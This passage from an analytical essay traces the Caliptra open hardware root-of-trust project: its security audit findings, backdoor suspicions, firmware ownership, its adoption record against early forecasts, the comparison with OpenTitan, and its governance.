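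Intel was already working with both companies on Project Kirkland, the method for encrypting TPM traffic. According to Russinovich and Kelly, Kirkland needed only firmware updates to the TPM and to the processor's existing root of trust, so Intel could take part without changing its silicon. Caliptra would have required Intel to build a shared block into its processors, alongside or instead of its own technology. Menting lists Intel's technologies, including Boot Guard, which protects startup, and TDX, which Azure uses for confidential virtual machines. According to Shah, Intel was still outside the group in April 2024 and was promoting its own on-chip security.

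By August 2026, CHIPS Alliance listed Intel as a Silver member, and Dirk Blevins of Intel was due to speak at that October's OCP summit on a panel the alliance had filed under Caliptra. This is weak evidence of adoption, because the alliance hosts many other projects and the panel was mainly about where AI workloads will run. An Arm engineer was on the program for another session filed under Caliptra, and CHIPS Alliance (2026) reported that Qualcomm had joined after a summit in Barcelona in April. None of this shows that the three companies' chips contain the Caliptra block.

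Microsoft had not forced Intel to adopt Caliptra by 2025 either. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025), a slide deck for that year's Hot Chips conference, listed confidential computing services on both Intel and AMD processors. Intel was evidently still selling to Microsoft without having announced a chip that contained Caliptra. This doesn't refute the prediction that suppliers would "eventually" have to adopt Caliptra, because the prediction had no deadline.

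### Suspicions of a backdoor

The Phoronix thread also contains the most hostile reactions to the launch, though it has only nine comments from anonymous readers. One asked whether Caliptra was "another hardware backdoor". Another did not want to pay for the extra silicon, and a third mocked the idea of trusting Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

The founders answered the question about backdoors by saying that anyone could read the code, but this was not true until the code was released in August 2023. That month, the security company NCC Group began examining the firmware for Microsoft. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023), the audit covered version 0.9.

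*Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) describes 30 person-days of work by two consultants on the ROM, the first-stage program and the runtime firmware. The RTL was outside the formal scope, but the consultants referred to it and briefly checked the circuit for elliptic-curve signatures. Of their 26 findings, none was critical, two were high risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational.

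One of the high-risk flaws would have defeated the check meant to stop altered Caliptra firmware from running. Caliptra shared its hashing circuit with the rest of the SoC, and each side had to lock the circuit before using it. The ROM did not confirm in a single, uninterruptible step that it held the lock, and it could read the circuit's result even while the SoC held the lock. A malicious SoC could exploit the timing to make the ROM verify a clean firmware image but load and run a malicious one.

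The other high-risk flaw was in the code that derives keys for different parts of the chip. A request from one part could change a setting that another part's key depended on. The chip might then sign a report with one key and supply a certificate for a different one. A verifier would reject that report even if all the firmware was genuine.

The consultants retested the code in October 2023 and wrote in their summary that the team had correctly fixed every finding, but their table lists 25 as fixed and one, an informational finding, as "Risk Accepted".

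Kisliakov and colleagues praised the choice of Rust and found only one low-impact case of memory corruption. But the firmware contained hundreds of "unsafe" blocks, in which the programmer turns off some of Rust's memory checks, and the consultants did not have time to review them all. They were more critical of the defenses against glitching, in which an attacker disturbs the chip's power or timing to make it skip an instruction. These defenses covered only part of the ROM and none of the later firmware. The consultants compared adding them function by function to "whack-a-mole" and recommended hardware sensors instead.

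They also questioned whether Caliptra was the root of trust. Because the SoC had to supply Caliptra's firmware, measurement started with the chip maker's code, which Caliptra could not verify. They urged the project to let Caliptra load its firmware directly from flash memory.

The audit was useful because it found the kind of bug that would otherwise have spread through the shared design to many companies' chips. It does less to address suspicions of a backdoor. Microsoft chose the auditors, though anyone who distrusts them can read the same public code. CHIPS Alliance later said that audits under SAFE, OCP's security review program, had also covered the RTL. But published RTL does not prove that a manufactured chip matches it, and a company could still put a backdoor in the processor or accelerator around Caliptra, which usually remains proprietary.

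A later rule deals with part of this problem. According to Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*, a manufacturer must pass a trademark audit before it can claim that a product uses Caliptra. Keysight promotes these audits, so it has a reason to make them sound necessary, but CHIPS Alliance also lists the trademark among the project's compliance requirements. At the Barcelona summit, Jasper van Woudenberg of Keysight explained how to prepare a product's RTL, ROM and firmware documentation for the audit. The audit should catch a company that changes the design and keeps the Caliptra name, but not necessarily a change made at the factory.

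### Who controls the firmware

Another Phoronix reader wrote that the user, not the hardware vendor, should decide which code runs on a device. The reader especially distrusted Google because of SafetyNet, a service that lets developers stop their Android apps from running on phones whose owners have taken full control of the software. A SemiAnalysis reader called Caliptra "very anti-open-source" if its purpose was to stop owners from running their own code.

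Kelly had addressed this in the SemiAnalysis article itself, noting that the owner can require its own authorization on top of the manufacturer's. The founders put it more bluntly in their 2023 Hot Chips slides as "vendor authored firmware only", with authorization by the owner.

The owner therefore has a veto over firmware. If Google buys a network card, it can prevent the card from running Caliptra firmware that Google has not approved, even if the manufacturer has signed it. But if Google fixes a bug in that firmware, it cannot run the fixed version unless the manufacturer signs it. The readers were right about this limit but probably wrong to picture themselves as the owners. The founders designed Caliptra for data centers, where the owner is usually a cloud company and a customer who rents the server gets a signed report without a veto.

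OpenTitan's developers made a different choice. Google wrote in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) that its chip supports "ownership transfer", which reduces the need for two parties to sign and leaves the owner in control of updates. Caliptra later gained a feature with the same name, but Kelly's *Caliptra 2.1* (2025) describes its purpose as "owner-endorsed code integrity", which sounds more like a stronger form of approval than a right to replace the manufacturer's code.

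### The forecast for 2024

SemiAnalysis made the most specific predictions at the launch. After talking to engineers at the summit, it wrote that Google and Microsoft were aiming to put Caliptra into their own chips in 2024, with AMD soon after. It also said it was "clear" that the two cloud companies would require a Caliptra-based root of trust in every compute, networking, memory and storage controller chip they bought.

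Microsoft had hoped for a final standard in early 2023, but version 1.0 came about a year later, in February 2024 according to the CHIPS Alliance roadmap and in March according to the specification. When Shah reported on it in April, the first chips were due in 2026. A new server chip usually takes more than a year to go from finished design to volume production, so a company that waited for version 1.0 could not have shipped one in 2024.

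Most readers of an article headlined "Going Into All Datacenter Chips" would have expected something they could find in a data center, and by that standard the forecast was at least a year or two early. If "implementation" meant only design work, though, Google's work would count, since it told Shah that it was integrating the block into its own chips in 2024.

Version 1.1, in September 2024, mostly fixed bugs and sped up signature checks. CHIPS Alliance's roadmap lists version 2.0 for April 2025, although the specification is dated July. Version 2.0 added signatures meant to withstand quantum computers and the optional subsystem for recovery. The subsystem has a second processor for the chip maker's own firmware, which Caliptra loads. This partly addresses the NCC consultants' complaint about relying on code that Caliptra cannot check.

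Kelly announced version 2.1 in October 2025. It added key exchange meant to withstand quantum computers and OCP L.O.C.K., a system that manages encryption keys inside storage drives and can prove that a drive has erased its data. Version 2.2, which CHIPS Alliance previewed in August 2026, adds a USB 2.0 connection that lets the chip receive firmware at startup.

According to Kelly, the complete 2.1 subsystem has 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them in cryptographic circuits and key storage. In the slides from August 2025, Adams Bridge, the circuit for the new quantum-resistant algorithms, accounts for 521,368 gates, almost a third of the total. The subsystem's second processor uses another 131,826. The gate count excludes memory and is not comparable with SemiAnalysis's early area estimate, which was for a much smaller block.

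Kelly warned in 2022 about extra features weakening security hardware, then announced many of them three years later, which is a little awkward. Most of the additions are security functions, and a chip maker can still use the core without the subsystem. But Caliptra's narrow scope was one of the best arguments for it, and each new interface gives auditors more to check.

### Which products contain it

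Menting wrote on 1 December 2025 that no vendor had announced an individual product line with Caliptra, and expected the pace to pick up in 2026. Kelly had claimed "broad adoption" less than two months earlier, without naming a product. Both statements could be accurate if the adoption consisted of designs still under development.

Menting seems to have missed an announcement from October 2024. StorageNewsletter's *ScaleFlux Unveils 3 New SoC Controllers, FX5016 PCIe 5.0 SSD Controller* presented the FC5116 as the first SSD controller to integrate Caliptra. ScaleFlux planned to send samples to customers soon and expected those customers to start production in 2025. It is unclear whether drives with the FC5116 went on sale on that schedule. The article also says that the FX5016 was already in production, but does not connect it with Caliptra.

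Axiado, which makes chips that manage and secure servers, says its Trusted Control/Compute Unit family now offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option. Elsewhere, it describes the Caliptra block as "soft IP integrated in the Axiado TCU design". Axiado is therefore claiming more than membership in the project, but neither statement shows that customers have received chips with the option.

It is unconfirmed whether the AST2700, a chip from the Taiwanese company ASPEED, contains Caliptra. The AST2700 is a BMC chip, one of the types that Google wants to contain Caliptra, and CHIPS Alliance lists ASPEED as a member of the Caliptra community. ASPEED's *Server Management* promotes the chip's features, including its 12 nm manufacturing process and four Arm cores. For a companion chip, the AST1840, Semicon Leaders Asia's *ASPEED and Lattice Partner to Deliver Flexible Server Management* mentions support for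 a startup function "based on the Caliptra 2.x Root of Trust". That could mean the AST1840 helps deliver firmware to a Caliptra block in another chip.

The founders have been vague about Caliptra's use in their own products. Microsoft's best-documented security chip is the Azure Integrated HSM, a hardware security module that stores cryptographic keys and performs operations with them. According to Kelly's slides, Microsoft was deploying it in all new Azure servers in 2025. The slides show Caliptra as a separate part of the same architecture and give no deployment figure for it, so the HSM's success is not evidence of Caliptra's. AMD does not seem to have named a processor that contains Caliptra. Google described its plans to Shah only in general terms.

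ScaleFlux and Axiado have announced products with Caliptra, but neither company confirmed in its announcement that a chip containing it had shipped. Such chips may still have shipped without any publicity, because Google and Microsoft have little reason to list every block in chips they use only in their own data centers, and other manufacturers may be waiting for the trademark audit before using the name.

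The prediction about suppliers has somewhat better support. Neither cloud company seems to have published a purchasing rule, but Google has said it is working with suppliers to get Caliptra into their chips. Microsoft and Google also developed L.O.C.K. with Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm, which all sell drives to data centers. At the October 2026 summit, two Samsung speakers were due to discuss how L.O.C.K. could meet FIPS, the US government's standard for cryptographic products. Drive makers would probably not put this much work into a design unless they expected large customers to ask for it.

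### OpenTitan reached production first

SemiAnalysis had called Caliptra the first instance of the open-source revolution coming to silicon, but on the public evidence, OpenTitan was first. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (February 2025) announced that Nuvoton had started making production chips, and Google reported in March 2026 that the chips were shipping in Chromebooks.

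Those are laptops, so this doesn't settle which project will reach data centers first. Google expected to deploy OpenTitan in its data centers later in 2026. OpenTitan had taken more than six years from its public launch to become a product anyone could buy, so Caliptra's delay is not unusual for open hardware. Caliptra also depends on other companies' schedules, because nobody can ship the block until the processor or drive controller around it is ready.

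In 2022, a Phoronix reader asked how Caliptra compared with OpenTitan. The two projects have since become more closely linked. Google says developers are adapting parts of OpenTitan for Caliptra, and lowRISC, the nonprofit that runs OpenTitan, helped extend the tests for version 2.2.

### An open license and a committee of four

Caliptra's RTL and firmware carry the same Apache 2.0 license as the VeeR core, so anyone may change them. Kelly's rule against proprietary versions of the firmware therefore relies on controls other than the license. A chip maker can legally build its own variant, but it may not be able to call the variant Caliptra, and Google or Microsoft can decline to buy it.

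Rambus, which sells its own security blocks, called Caliptra a "welcome step" and published a white paper on using its RT-660 core for the same purposes. A chip with the Rambus core might produce similar reports, but the customer would still have to trust one company's implementation, which is what Caliptra's founders wanted to get away from.

The founders also control the official version. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA make up the technical committee, which decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, so any three can overrule the fourth and any two can block a change. The committee also decides on governance and who may use the trademark, and CHIPS Alliance makes it responsible for merging changes into the code.

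Outsiders can attend meetings and contribute code after signing a standard agreement. For a larger change, CHIPS Alliance asks them to submit a public proposal, with a test plan and a named maintainer, for the committee to review. Marvell, which Shah listed among the companies developing Caliptra, has proposed using Caliptra to distribute encryption keys to other parts of a chip. Marvell can do much of the engineering, but it has no vote on whether the result becomes part of Caliptra.

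It is hard to put the same code in every chip without some central control. As a compromise, version 2.0 keeps the core firmware under the founders' control but lets chip makers customize the second processor. Customers can infer less from the identical core when more of a product's security depends on that second processor.
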